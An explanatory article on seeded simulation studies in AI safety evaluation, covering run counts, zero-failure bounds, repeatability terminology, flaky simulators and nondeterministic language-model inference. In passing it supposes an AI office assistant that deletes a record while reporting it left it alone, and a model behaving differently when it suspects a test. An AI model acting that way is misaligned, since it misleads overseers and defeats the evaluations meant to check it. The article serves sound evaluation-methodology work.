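# Seeded simulation results in AI safety research: reproducibility, run counts and zero-failure outcomes

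## What a seeded simulation study is and what it claims

In a seeded simulation study, researchers run a system many times inside a computer model of its surroundings and count how often some outcome occurs. They fix in advance the numbers, called seeds, that start the model's random choices. AI safety researchers use such studies to look for dangerous behaviour before anyone depends on the system. A simulated robot can knock over a simulated person without harm, and a researcher who sees something odd can replay the same run. Some of these studies record no unsafe actions in a large number of runs. The conclusions a reader can draw from that result depend on how the researchers obtained it and what the reader takes it to be about.

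### The parts of a study

An invented study serves as the example throughout. A research team tests an AI office assistant, a language model that can read files, send messages and change records in a simulated company. The team runs each of 20 scenarios with 50 seeds, for a total of 1,000 runs, and reports "zero unsafe actions in 1,000 runs".

The assistant is the *agent*, the thing under test. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the AI company Anthropic, describes an agent as a language model together with the program that passes it inputs and carries out its tool calls, so a test of the agent tests both. The *simulator* is the software that stands in for the world. Here it holds the simulated company's files and staff, and updates them after each action.

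A *scenario* is the task, environment and starting conditions of a run, apart from what the seed varies. An example is an instruction to clear out last year's invoices in a company whose archive also holds records that the assistant is not allowed to delete. A *run* is one execution of the task, from reset to end. The *seed* is a number that the team gives the simulator at the start of a run. It determines the details that the simulator leaves to chance, such as the order in which messages arrive.

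An *unsafe action* is whatever meets the study's written definition of a safety failure, in this case deleting or disclosing a record without permission. The *failure detector* is whatever determines whether a run contained one. Anthropic describes the main options, which it calls "graders". Checks written in code are fast and cheap, but they can misjudge unforeseen behaviour. A second language model can judge more flexibly, but its verdicts vary and need calibration against human ones. Human reviewers set the standard but are slow and expensive. What the detector examines also matters, because an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. An assistant could likewise delete a record and write that it left the record alone, and a detector that reads only the assistant's messages would miss the deletion.

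Vocabulary differs between research groups. Anthropic's engineers write "task" and "trial" roughly where "scenario" and "run" stand here.

### Chance, distributions and confidence

The random details of a run come from a *pseudorandom number generator*, an algorithm whose output looks random but is fully determined by its internal state. Each step outputs a number and updates the state. The seed sets the starting state, so the same generator with the same seed should give the same sequence. Bertrand, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness* that simulation researchers need to trace what a program did and rerun an experiment on identical numbers, and that they also need the sequences in different experiments to be statistically independent of each other.

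The simulator turns the numbers into events according to a *probability distribution*, which lists the possible events and how likely each one is. For example, the simulated manager might answer a request for permission with yes, no or silence, each a third of the time. The *failure rate*, written p, is the probability that a run drawn from a stated distribution contains an unsafe action. Because p depends on the distribution as well as the agent, it may rise or fall if the manager instead stays silent nine times out of ten, even if the agent is unchanged.

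Two runs are *independent* if the result of one gives no information about the result of the other, once the failure rate is known. The probabilities of independent results can be multiplied. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of its trials, whose chance of succeeding three times in a row is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%. Multiplying gives the wrong answer if the trials are copies of one another, because one success then guarantees the other two and the chance of three is 75%.

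A *confidence level* describes how reliable a statistical method is over many uses. For a zero-failure result, the method gives an *upper bound*, the largest failure rate still compatible with the data at that level. For 1,000 independent runs without a failure, the upper bound at the 95% level is about 0.3%. The 95% means that if the team repeated the whole study many times with new runs, its bound would fall below the true failure rate in at most 5% of the repetitions, not that the agent is safe with 95% probability.

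### What a published report looks like

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, tested software that checks a robot's actions against a set of rules and can stop or reverse them. They worked entirely in simulation, with a robot arm on a mobile base. For each combination of method and task, they ran 200 randomised trials from each of five named seeds (42, 123, 456, 789 and 1024), or 1,000 trials in all. They also list the versions of the programming language, simulator and operating system, and they published the code with a script that regenerates every table. The headline figures are averages over the five seeds, with a standard deviation to show how much the seeds differed. On average, the software blocked 96.2% of unauthorised actions, plus or minus 2.7 percentage points.

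That study uses one seed for every 200 trials, while the invented study uses one seed for each run of a scenario. Readers therefore can't tell from the phrase "1,000 runs" how many seeds were used.

Qin and colleagues report that in 1,000 trials the software never blocked an action that the rules allowed. Their breakdown of the decisions shows that 493 of the trials involved an allowed action, so this error was possible only in those. They attribute the result to the simulation's clear line between allowed and forbidden actions, and they expect some wrongful blocking in real deployments, where rules are less clear-cut.

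### Three claims in one sentence

Readers can take "zero unsafe actions in 1,000 runs" as a claim about the runs, about the simulator or about real use.

As a claim about the runs, the result means that the assistant did nothing unsafe in these 1,000 runs. Even this goes a little beyond the data, which show only that nobody *recorded* an unsafe action. Accepting the claim means assuming that the failure detector catches everything that meets the written definition, and that the team counted every run it made. There is some reason to check the first assumption when a result is this uniform, because a detector that never fires may be broken. Anthropic gives similar advice about tasks that a leading model fails in every one of many trials, where the task is usually broken and the agent is not incapable.

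The claim about the simulator is that the assistant's failure rate there is low, so that another 1,000 runs would contain few unsafe actions or none. This is a prediction, and it needs more:

- The runs must be draws from a stated distribution.
- They must be independent, or the analysis must allow for the ways in which they are not.
- The team must not have chosen its seeds, its scenarios or its stopping point in the light of the results.
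- The agent in the new runs must be the same agent.

The claim about the office assistant can also be narrow, covering fresh seeds in the same 20 scenarios, or broad, covering office tasks of that general sort. NIST's *New Report*, which introduced the US standards institute's 2026 guidance on statistical models for AI evaluation, makes a similar distinction between a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions and its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The margin of error is larger for the wider population because the benchmark's questions are only a sample of it. The team has 1,000 runs to support the narrow claim but only 20 scenarios to support the broad one, however many seeds it runs on each.

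The claim about use is that the assistant is safe in a real company. For this to be true, the simulator must resemble the company in every respect that affects safety, and real tasks must resemble the scenarios in kind and frequency. The written definition of an unsafe action must cover the harms the company cares about. The assistant must behave the same way when it has no reason to suspect a test. Researchers call a model's recognition or suspicion of a test *evaluation awareness*. The failure rate must also be low enough given how many tasks the company will hand over and how much damage one failure would do.

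Qin and colleagues do not make this claim about their own study. They triggered six kinds of runtime violation equally often, and they note that these would not be equally common in real deployments. A physical robot would add sensor noise and communication delays. They also write that using five seeds controls for random variation but cannot remove a systematic bias in the program that generates the scenarios.

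### Repeatability, reproducibility and replicability

Researchers fix seeds so that they and others can get the same result again. Three words describe this, and their history is a muddle.

*Artifact Review and Badging*, a guide for reviewers from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), defines three terms. *Repeatability* means that researchers can reliably repeat their own computation with the same setup. *Reproducibility* means that an independent group can get the same result with the original authors' code and data. *Replicability* means that an independent group can get the same result with code and data it developed itself.

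*Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a report by the US National Academies, gives definitions close to these but draws the line between the two terms in a different place. A result is reproducible if the same data, code, methods and conditions of analysis give consistent results. It is replicable if studies of the same question, each with its own data, give consistent results, even if the original investigators run the second study. The report also calls findings "generalizable" if they hold in other contexts or populations, which is roughly what the claim about use requires.

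Other authors have used the words the other way round. Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, sorted disciplines into those that make no distinction between the terms, those that call a rerun of the original code "reproduction", and those that call it "replication". ACM belonged to the last group from 2016, when it drew on the vocabulary of physical measurement. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) records that it then swapped the two definitions to match the rest of science. The archived version 1.0 of ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* now has the label "different team, different experimental setup" directly above a definition that requires the same measuring system. Language processing, the field closest to the office assistant, also lacks agreed definitions. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists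 definitions from six contexts and finds them incompatible with each other.

Suppose an outside group runs the invented team's code with 1,000 new seeds and again finds no unsafe action. The group has reproduced the result under ACM's current wording, since it used the team's own code, but has come closer to replicating it under the National Academies' wording, since it collected new data. Saying what stayed the same is clearer. *Bitwise repeatability* means that a rerun gives identical output, down to the last bit. *Distributional reproducibility* means that fresh runs give the same rates within sampling error, though single runs differ. Fixed seeds help with bitwise repeatability, but only distributional reproducibility bears on the failure rate, because rerunning the old seeds adds no new draws from the distribution.

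### Repeatable and wrong

In *Re-run, Repeat, Reproduce, Reuse, Replicate*, Benureau and Rougier (2017) give a small example of how a fixed seed can mislead. Their program simulates a walker who takes ten steps, each up or down with equal probability. With the seed 439, in the versions of Python they used, all ten steps go up, which happens in a fair walk about once in 1,024 tries. The output is repeatable, but anyone who saw only that run would think the walker always climbs. Benureau and Rougier recommend repeating the simulation with many seeds and checking that the conclusion holds.

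The same thing has happened in published research. *Small data problems in political research* (De Vos and Verberne, 2021) re-examined a guide to machine learning for scholars of public administration, in which Anastasopoulos and Whitford trained a program to spot tweets about the moral reputation of US government agencies. They used the seed 41616 to split 200 hand-labelled tweets into 140 for training and 60 for testing. They reported a precision of 86.7%, meaning that 86.7% of the tweets the program picked out were about moral reputation. De Vos and Verberne reran the code and got exactly the same results. They then changed only the seed, trying every value from 1 to 1,000. Precision ranged from 30% to 100%, with an average of 67%, and only six seeds matched or beat the published figure. The seed here determined how the data was split instead of what happened in a simulator, but the problem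 is the same, because the original result depended on an arbitrary number that happened to give an unusually high score, and rerunning the code with that number reproduced it every time.

With 50 seeds per scenario, the office assistant's zero failures can't be due to one lucky seed, but adding seeds doesn't correct an error that all the runs share. *Reproducible Research Can Still Be Wrong* (Leek and Peng, 2015) points out that an analysis can be fully reproducible and still suffer from poor design, missing data or an omitted factor. The National Academies illustrate the problem with an archery target, where three arrows close together in the outer ring are precise but inaccurate. If nobody knows where the bull's eye is, the tight grouping isn't evidence that the archer hit it. The true failure rate is unknown in the same way. Suppose the team's failure detector checks for deleted records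 in the company's main database but not in the backup. Any group that repeats the 1,000 runs, on any computer, will then count zero failures, even if the assistant wiped the backup in half of them.

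## How a seed makes a simulation repeatable

To check the office assistant's 1,000 runs by repeating them, a researcher must be able to reproduce each run exactly. The seed determines the generator's numbers, and the simulator turns those numbers into events. The events and the assistant's actions make up the *trajectory*, the full record of the run. A rerun matches the original only if the generator, the simulator and the assistant all produce the same results both times.

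### From seed to trajectory

The *linear congruential generator*, one of the oldest kinds, is simple enough to work by hand. It multiplies its state by a constant, adds another constant and keeps the remainder after dividing by a third. With small constants, the rule might be:

new state = (5 × old state + 3) mod 16

Here "mod 16" means the remainder after division by 16. With a seed of 7, the rule gives 5 × 7 + 3 = 38, which leaves a remainder of 6. From 6 the rule gives 33, which leaves 1, and from 1 it gives 8. The generator outputs each new state, so the seed 7 always produces 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15 and so on. After 16 steps it has produced every number from 0 to 15 once and is back at 7, so the sequence repeats.

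Suppose the simulated company uses the first number to determine which of two messages arrives first, and the invoice request comes first if the number is below 8. Later numbers determine how the manager answers the assistant's requests for permission: 0 to 5 means yes, 6 to 10 means no, and 11 to 15 means silence, which divides the 16 values as evenly as possible. Under seed 7, the invoice request arrives first and the manager's answers are yes, no and silence. An assistant that always acts the same way in the same circumstances will produce the same trajectory every time the simulation runs with seed 7.

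This generator has far too few states for real work. Seeds 7 and 23 leave the same remainder when divided by 16, so they give identical streams. A team that ran 50 seeds on a scenario would get at most 16 different runs. Generators in practical use have so many states that this is not a concern.

### Why one shared generator is fragile

Many simulators draw all their random numbers from a single generator. The team might later add a simulated printer that sometimes jams and that draws one number from that generator just after the messages arrive.

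| Draw | Number | Use in the original simulator | Use once the printer is added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | Invoice request arrives first | Invoice request arrives first |
| 2 | 1 | Manager's first answer: yes | Printer |
| 3 | 8 | Manager's second answer: no | Manager's first answer: no |
| 4 | 11 | Manager's third answer: silence | Manager's second answer: silence |
| 5 | 10 | Not yet used | Manager's third answer: no |

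The manager now refuses the first request, even though nobody changed the manager. The old trajectories no longer replay, and someone comparing results from before and after might conclude that the printer had affected the assistant's safety.

The agent can cause the same shift. If the simulator draws a delivery delay for every message, an agent that sends one extra message will get different random values for the rest of the run.

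The team can fix this by giving each component its own stream in each run. If the manager's generator starts at 4, its numbers are 7, 6 and 1, and the answers are no, no and yes however often the printer draws. But the team has to choose the starting states carefully, because streams that look separate can be almost copies of each other. The message generator starts at 7 and produces 6, 1 and 8, so the manager would use the same numbers as the messages, one draw later.

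*Splitting* avoids this by deriving all the starting states from one root seed. A scrambling function combines the root seed with a label for the component and run, so even similar labels give unrelated states. The Python library NumPy can "spawn" child seeds from a parent in this way. JAX, another Python library, requires the programmer to pass a key to every random function and to split the key to get a new stream.

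A *counter-based generator* calculates each number directly from a key and the number's position in the sequence, without keeping a running state. For example, it calculates the hundredth number from the key and the number 100. The key identifies the root seed, the component and the run. This suits simulations that run in parallel, because the order in which processors generate the numbers doesn't change their values.

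Even with separate streams, if the assistant asks the manager one more question than before, the manager's later answers shift. To prevent this, the team can label each draw with the event it decides, such as "permission to delete file 12", instead of its position in the stream.

### World seeds and agent seeds

The agent may also make random choices, so a study often needs two seeds. A *world seed* fixes the simulator's random events, and an *agent seed* fixes the agent's random choices.

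It is easy to seed one random generator and leave another unseeded. *NetForge RL* (Jankowski, 2026) presents a simulator for training AI agents to defend computer networks and includes a short sample program. The program seeds the environment with 0 but picks the agents' actions with NumPy's global random generator, which the program never seeds. Two runs should therefore be expected to differ, although the simulated network itself is repeatable.

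*MC-EvoBench* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) set the world seed and the agent seed separately. It tested whether agents in the video game Minecraft perform better after practising on related tasks. Every transfer test used world seed 31, with agent seeds from 5100 to 5104. The estimates therefore show how results vary between agent seeds in one fixed world, but not how they would differ in other worlds. If the office team had fixed the world seed and varied only the agent seed, its 50 runs of a scenario would have been 50 attempts at the same day in the same company.

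Researchers can also use the same seeds for two systems in order to compare them. Simulation researchers call this method *common random numbers*. Both systems then face the same easy and hard circumstances, and much of the luck cancels out. For results A and B, the variance (a measure of spread) of the difference is:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The last term, the covariance, is positive when the two systems tend to do well and badly on the same seeds. Suppose an old version of the assistant fails in 10% of runs and a new version in 8%, with 1,000 runs each. With different seeds, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of its sampling error) is about 1.3 percentage points, so the two-point gap could easily be due to chance. If the versions share seeds and the new one fails only where the old one did, the standard error falls to about 0.4 points and the improvement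 is clear.

Song and colleagues used the same seeds in every condition and published the score for each seed, so readers can check how much pairing the runs by seed helped. When they compared related practice with no practice on making wooden tools, the variance of the difference was about half what unpaired scores with the same spread would give. On a task with different species of wood, it was about a third larger than unpaired scores would give. Five seeds give only rough estimates, but they are enough to show that sharing a seed does not guarantee a benefit, since the same random number may determine different events once two agents act differently.

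The method works better when the shared events don't depend on what the agent does. In *ERRAND*, Wu, Ding and Huang (2026) studied how an agent should divide its effort between doing tasks and rechecking facts that may be out of date. Facts in their simulated world changed on a schedule, without warning. In one pair of runs with the same seed, a bomb's required fuse changed from short to long at step 641 for both agents. One agent learned the new value at step 690 while on another errand, and its delivery at step 722 succeeded. The other had last checked at step 503, and its delivery failed at step 720. Because the change came at the same step in both runs, it can't explain why only one delivery succeeded.

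### What a seed leaves open

A seed controls only the numbers that come from the generators it starts. A program can vary for other reasons.

| Source of variation | How a rerun comes to differ | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | Dates, timeouts and delays depend on when and how fast the program runs | A simulated clock |
| Thread order | Parallel tasks finish in a different order | A fixed order, or a single processor core |
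| Unordered collections | The program goes through a set of names or files in a different order | Sorting, with a fixed rule for ties |
| Physics step size | The simulator advances time in different increments | A fixed step |
| Software versions | A new version uses random numbers differently | An exact copy of the software |
| Network services | A website or database returns something new | Recorded replies |

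*Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, by Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, gives an example of the clock problem. A slow computer might need ten seconds to simulate one second of driving, while a fast one needs two. If the simulator schedules its tasks by real time, those tasks run at different points in the simulation on the two machines.

Physics steps cause a similar problem. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) explains that a game engine often makes its next physics step as long as the last frame took. This keeps a game smooth on a slow computer, but it makes the movement of objects depend on the computer's speed.

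Chance and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to blame rounding errors, as people often do, when repeated runs give different results. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds most fractions, so (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, whereas 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Each answer is the same every time, and the result varies only if something else, such as thread order, changes the order of the additions. A difference in the last digit can then grow over a long run until a simulated car brakes a moment later than it did in another run.

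Unordered collections can be harder to notice. Chance and colleagues describe a route-finding program that has to choose between equally good routes. If the order in which it considers them depends on an internal detail of the software, a seemingly unrelated update can change a pedestrian's route. In the simulated company, such an update could change which of two equally available colleagues receives a confidential file.

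Language models add sources of variation of their own, which the next section covers.

### Evidence from driving simulators

Much of the evidence comes from tests of self-driving software. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) notes that seeded simulators should in theory behave identically on every execution, but that common ones don't, for reasons including physics calculations, image rendering and parallel processing. Engineers call a test *flaky* if its result changes between reruns even though the test and the system under test have not changed.

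Chance and colleagues measured how much movements varied between repeated runs in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on the Unreal game engine. They set up six tests at a T-junction, with vehicles, pedestrians or both, and with or without a collision. All vehicles and pedestrians followed preset paths, so no driving software added variation. They repeated each test 1,000 times with a fixed physics step of 0.05 seconds, and also ran other programs alongside the simulator to test the effect of a busy computer. They accepted a deviation of up to 1 cm.

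The tests with only pedestrians repeated to within a trillionth of a metre. Vehicles that didn't collide deviated from their average path by up to 7 cm, and when a vehicle hit a pedestrian, the deviation reached 59 cm. All six tests stayed within 1 cm only after the researchers excluded everything that followed a collision and every run on a computer working at more than 75% of its capacity. In earlier experiments, they tried Unreal's own settings for more repeatable behaviour and found no significant improvement.

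A few repeats can easily mislead. In one preliminary result, the paths were practically identical in 997 of 1,000 runs but were off by more than about 10 cm in the other three. If deviations occur at that rate, someone who ran 100 repeats would see none about 74% of the time.

A deviation of a few centimetres may not affect the verdict on a run. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, therefore counted safety violations instead of measuring paths. They ran 128 CARLA scenarios ten times each with the same driving software, and the counts varied between repetitions in 31.3% of the scenarios. In one scenario, the self-driving car met another car at a four-way stop. It passed safely in one repetition, hit the other car in a second and got stuck in a third. In a fourth, it got stuck, tried to force its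 way through, and hit both the other car and a motorcyclist. A team that ran this scenario only once could have seen the safe passage and recorded no failure.

In the later study, which used a newer version of CARLA and 220 short scenarios, Osikowicz and colleagues found that 96 scenarios (43.6%) were flaky. They counted a scenario as flaky if the number of violations of any safety requirement changed between runs, so some of the 96 may have failed every time in different ways rather than switching between passing and failing. Collisions with other vehicles were among the most variable results. The researchers suspect that a known fault in CARLA's collision detection is partly responsible. If so, some of the variation comes from how failures are detected and not from the driving.

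The study also found that runs can give the same verdict without being bitwise identical. The detailed records of all 220 scenarios differed between reruns, and in 217 of them the difference appeared within the first three observations, which suggests that the cause is how CARLA sets up a scenario. But 124 scenarios gave the same violation counts in all ten runs.

MetaDrive, a lighter simulator, was much more repeatable. Only 71 of 1,500 scenarios showed any difference in their detailed records, and 3 of 1,000 were flaky in a separate test. Osikowicz and colleagues used different scenarios and driving software for the two simulators, so the figures don't allow a fair comparison, but they show that a driving simulator can come close to full repeatability.

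Flaky runs can also distort automated searches for dangerous scenarios. A search that uses each result to decide what to try next may abandon a dangerous scenario because the driving system happened to pass it once. Osikowicz and colleagues cite *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023), which studied such searches, as evidence that the distortion can be substantial.

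*Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of test cases were flaky, depending on the definition of failure, and that the researchers removed them from their dataset. Removing flaky tests is reasonable when the aim is to train a program on clear examples, but it would be risky in a safety study, because a scenario whose outcome changes after a tiny disturbance may be one in which the system is close to failing.

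The company simulation has no physics, so it should be easier to repeat than a simulation of a traffic junction. If its runs still vary under a fixed seed, that variation is part of the distribution the runs are drawn from, and the distribution may depend on the team's computers and how busy they were. Another group could then use the same seeds and observe an unsafe action, even though the first team accurately reported zero failures.

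### Testing whether a run replays

The most direct test of repeatability is to run the simulation twice with the same seed and compare the trajectories. A full trajectory can be very long, so programmers usually compare *hashes*. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short code, and changing a single bit of the data almost certainly changes the code. Programmers write every observation, action and result to a file in a fixed format, compute the file's hash, and check whether the rerun gives the same one. If they also store a hash for each step, they can find where two runs first differ.

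Jankowski builds such tests into NetForge RL. Each episode has its own generator, and a reset reseeds every stateful component. Log timestamps come from a simulated clock whose starting point depends on the seed. One test compares a run with the stored fingerprint of a reference trajectory. Another hashes everything the agents can observe and checks that two environments running alternately in one program don't affect each other. These tests run automatically whenever the code changes, so a programmer who adds an unseeded draw should find out immediately.

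Jankowski's environment also has to give different results for different seeds. A simulator that ignored its seed would pass any replay test. If the office simulator had that fault, and the assistant always behaved the same way, the team's 50 runs of each scenario would be one run repeated 50 times.

Other fingerprints cover only the inputs. Song and colleagues use hashes to identify the files that carry an agent's experience from one task to the next. Matching hashes show that two runs began with the same files, but not that the runs proceeded the same way. In ERRAND, every run starts by recording a fingerprint of its measuring code, task list, schedule of changes and seed, and Wu and colleagues compare runs only if the fingerprints match. They also run both sides of each comparison on the same machine. They say that the fingerprint fixes the simulated world while the language model's choices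 still vary, so a rerun reproduces the world and the overall distribution of results but not the figures for a single run.

A successful replay is also only limited evidence that a simulation is repeatable. If three runs in 1,000 deviate, as in the preliminary CARLA tests, running a seed twice will reveal the problem less than 1% of the time. A test on one computer also doesn't show whether the results would repeat on another. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend checking at least 30 scenarios ten times each before the main experiment, which takes about 25 hours if each run lasts five minutes. The office team has only 20 scenarios, so it could choose one seed for each and run it ten times, for 200 runs in all.

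### What to archive for a rerun

A list of seeds is of little use without the software that turned them into events. The random walk in the previous section went up ten times under seed 439 only in particular versions of Python. To let others repeat the 1,000 runs, the team should keep:

- the commit, meaning the identifier of the exact version of the code, for the simulator, the agent's program and the analysis;
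- the digest of the container, which is a hash of the packaged software environment (a label such as "latest" may refer to something else a month later);
- the configuration, including scenarios, time limits, tool permissions, model version and settings, and the type of computer;
- the world seed and agent seed of every run, with the rule for deriving each component's stream;
- the complete logs of all runs, including those that crashed or that the team abandoned, with their hashes;
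- the version of the failure detector, including the model and instructions if a language model did the grading.

The seed list should contain the actual seed numbers. In MC-EvoBench, labels such as "seed0" only name records, and the seeds are in separate fields.

Logs let a team examine runs that can't be replayed and recheck the detector's verdicts. If the detector never checked the backup, as in the previous section's example, the team can apply a corrected detector to the logs of all 1,000 original runs, provided they include the state of the backup. If the logs include only the assistant's messages and the main database, the team must rerun everything to recover the missing information, which works only if the runs replay exactly.

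## Why language-model agents can differ under the same seed

A seeded simulator repeats its events only if the assistant repeats its actions. The assistant is a language model, which can return different text for the same input even with the same agent seed. Two runs of the same scenario can therefore diverge at the assistant's first message, even though nothing in the simulated company has changed.

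### How a model picks each word

A language model writes one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a score, known as a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. A program called the sampler converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token, which becomes part of the input for the next step. The probability of token i is:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

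Here z(i) is the logit of token i, the sum runs over all tokens, and T is the *temperature*, which controls how strongly the sampler favours tokens with high logits.

Suppose the assistant has written "I will now" and only three tokens are plausible: "archive" with a logit of 2, "delete" with 1 and "ask" with 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5, "archive" rises to 87%. At 0, the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest logit, which is called *greedy decoding*.

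At higher temperatures, the sampler draws a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.665 gives "archive", one between 0.665 and 0.910 gives "delete", and anything higher gives "ask". The agent seed fixes the random number, but the logits determine the boundaries. If the number is 0.6655 and a tiny change in the logits moves the first boundary to 0.666, "delete" becomes "archive" under the same seed. Greedy decoding uses no random number, so the seed doesn't affect it. Its output changes only when the top two tokens' logits are so close that a tiny change reverses their order.

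### From a rounding error to a different run

Rounding can change the logits, just as it made the sum of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in the previous section depend on the order of the additions. The computer stores each of these numbers with a small error because none has an exact binary form, much as 1/3 has no exact decimal form. Adding 0.1 and 0.2 first gives 0.30000000000000004 after rounding, and adding 0.3 then gives 0.6000000000000001. Adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives exactly 0.5 because their errors cancel, and adding 0.1 then gives 0.6.

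That difference is about 10⁻¹⁶, but language models usually run in much coarser number formats. In one called BF16, the next number after 1 is 1.0078125. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the two small numbers are added first, they make 0.0043, and adding 1 gives a sum that rounds up to 1.0078125. If 0.0016 and 1 are added first, the sum rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 still gives 1, which is almost 0.8% lower.

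Yuan and colleagues tested four models with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word, on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and number of questions processed together. Where two answers to the same question first differed, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% under one setup. Under another, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the model wrote "have" instead of "know".

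From then on, the two answers contain different text, and later differences no longer depend on rounding. On a competition mathematics test, the accuracy of one model that reasons at length before answering had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 setups. On a larger test of 500 problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point. In FP32, a more precise format that uses twice the memory, the variation on the competition test disappeared.

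A changed word can affect the outcome in more ways when the model acts as an agent. If the office assistant writes "check" instead of "list", it may open a different folder first. It then reads different files and may ask the manager a question it didn't ask in the other run. If the simulator uses one shared random generator, that question also shifts every later random event.

### How other users' traffic changes the answer

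*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, argues that these differences usually don't come from the unpredictable order in which a GPU finishes the thousands of calculations it does at once, although that is a common explanation. A GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets exactly the same bits each time. A whole model server also produces exactly the same bits each time if it receives exactly the same requests together.

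A language model can give different outputs under the same seed because its rounding errors depend on how busy the server is. The server groups requests from different users into a *batch*, whose size varies with traffic. The *kernels*, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU, divide up their work differently for different batch sizes because that is faster. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. With only one request, the kernel splits the sum between two processors, which gives (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, there is enough work for each processor to add a whole row in order, which gives ((a + b) + c) + d. The two results can differ in their last digits. One user's traffic can therefore change the rounding in another user's answer, even though no information passes between them.

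Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, so a repeatability test that stopped after 100 tokens would have found no variation. They diverged at token 103, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

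The company then replaced the kernels with *batch-invariant* ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds and an improved one took 42.

### Deterministic serving in late 2026

Teams that run an open model on their own machines can now switch on batch invariance in vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes the option, which was still in beta in November 2026. The option supports many recent NVIDIA and AMD GPUs and some Intel processors, and the developers list the models they have tested it with.

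Batch size is not the only thing that varies. A server may process a long prompt in pieces, or reuse stored calculations from an earlier request that began with the same text. Agents give it many chances to do so, because they send a growing conversation back to the model at every step. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared the logits from pairs of executions that should have matched. These are the results for vLLM's batch-invariant mode, using whichever of two attention kernels matched more often:

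| What differed between the two executions | Llama3.1-8B: identical pairs | Gemma3-4B: identical pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Size and order of the batch | 296 of 296 | 242 of 296 |
| How the server divided the prompt | 90 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Producing a response token by token, or processing it as part of a prompt | 384 of 384 | 192 of 384 |
| Reuse of stored calculations | 14 of 14 | 13 of 14 |

Llama 3.1 is on vLLM's list of tested models and Gemma 3 is not, so the failures are a reason to check the list before relying on the option. The text need not have changed as often as the logits, because most small differences leave the top token in place. The deterministic mode of SGLang, an alternative to vLLM, also had mismatches on Gemma in every category. Qin, Du and colleagues built a server called Vosti and partly verified it by mathematical proof. It matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven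 models, but was slower than the standard modes of vLLM and SGLang.

Speed is the main obstacle to deterministic output. Zhao and colleagues found that vLLM's batch-invariant mode reduced the amount of text a server produced per second by up to 74%. Their system recovers much of the lost speed by keeping the faster kernels and padding batches to a fixed size. In a test for *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed deterministic output cut the speed of its whole batch of eleven by 56%. Commercial providers therefore have little reason to offer deterministic output to everyone.

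Even a batch-invariant server usually guarantees the same output only on the same hardware and software. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, tested seven matrix multiplications on three types of NVIDIA GPU. None of the seven gave bit-identical results on all three types with an earlier method that calculates in FP32. All seven did with the researchers' own kernels, which cover only part of the model's arithmetic.

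### Causes that no kernel fixes

Many teams use a provider's model instead of running one themselves, so they don't control the server. OpenAI offers a seed for one of its interfaces and promises "(mostly) deterministic" outputs in its *Advanced usage* guide. Each reply includes a *system fingerprint*, a code that changes when OpenAI alters its setup, which it expects to do a few times a year. OpenAI also warns of a small chance that outputs will differ even when the seed, settings and fingerprint all match. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, says some variation is not uncommon in that case. A user on OpenAI's forum points out in the thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* that OpenAI has marked the seed as deprecated in the interface that offers it, and that the newer interface has no seed setting.

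Temperature 0 may not be available either. Anthropic rejects any request to Claude Opus 5 that changes the temperature from its default. OpenRouter passes requests on to many companies' models, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* warns that it ignores the temperature setting for that model. A team using OpenRouter could therefore set the temperature to 0, get no error message and publish a setting that never took effect.

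Defaults also change between versions. A request with no extended reasoning setting runs without extended reasoning on Claude Opus 4.8 and with it on Opus 5. Once a provider withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can rerun studies that used it.

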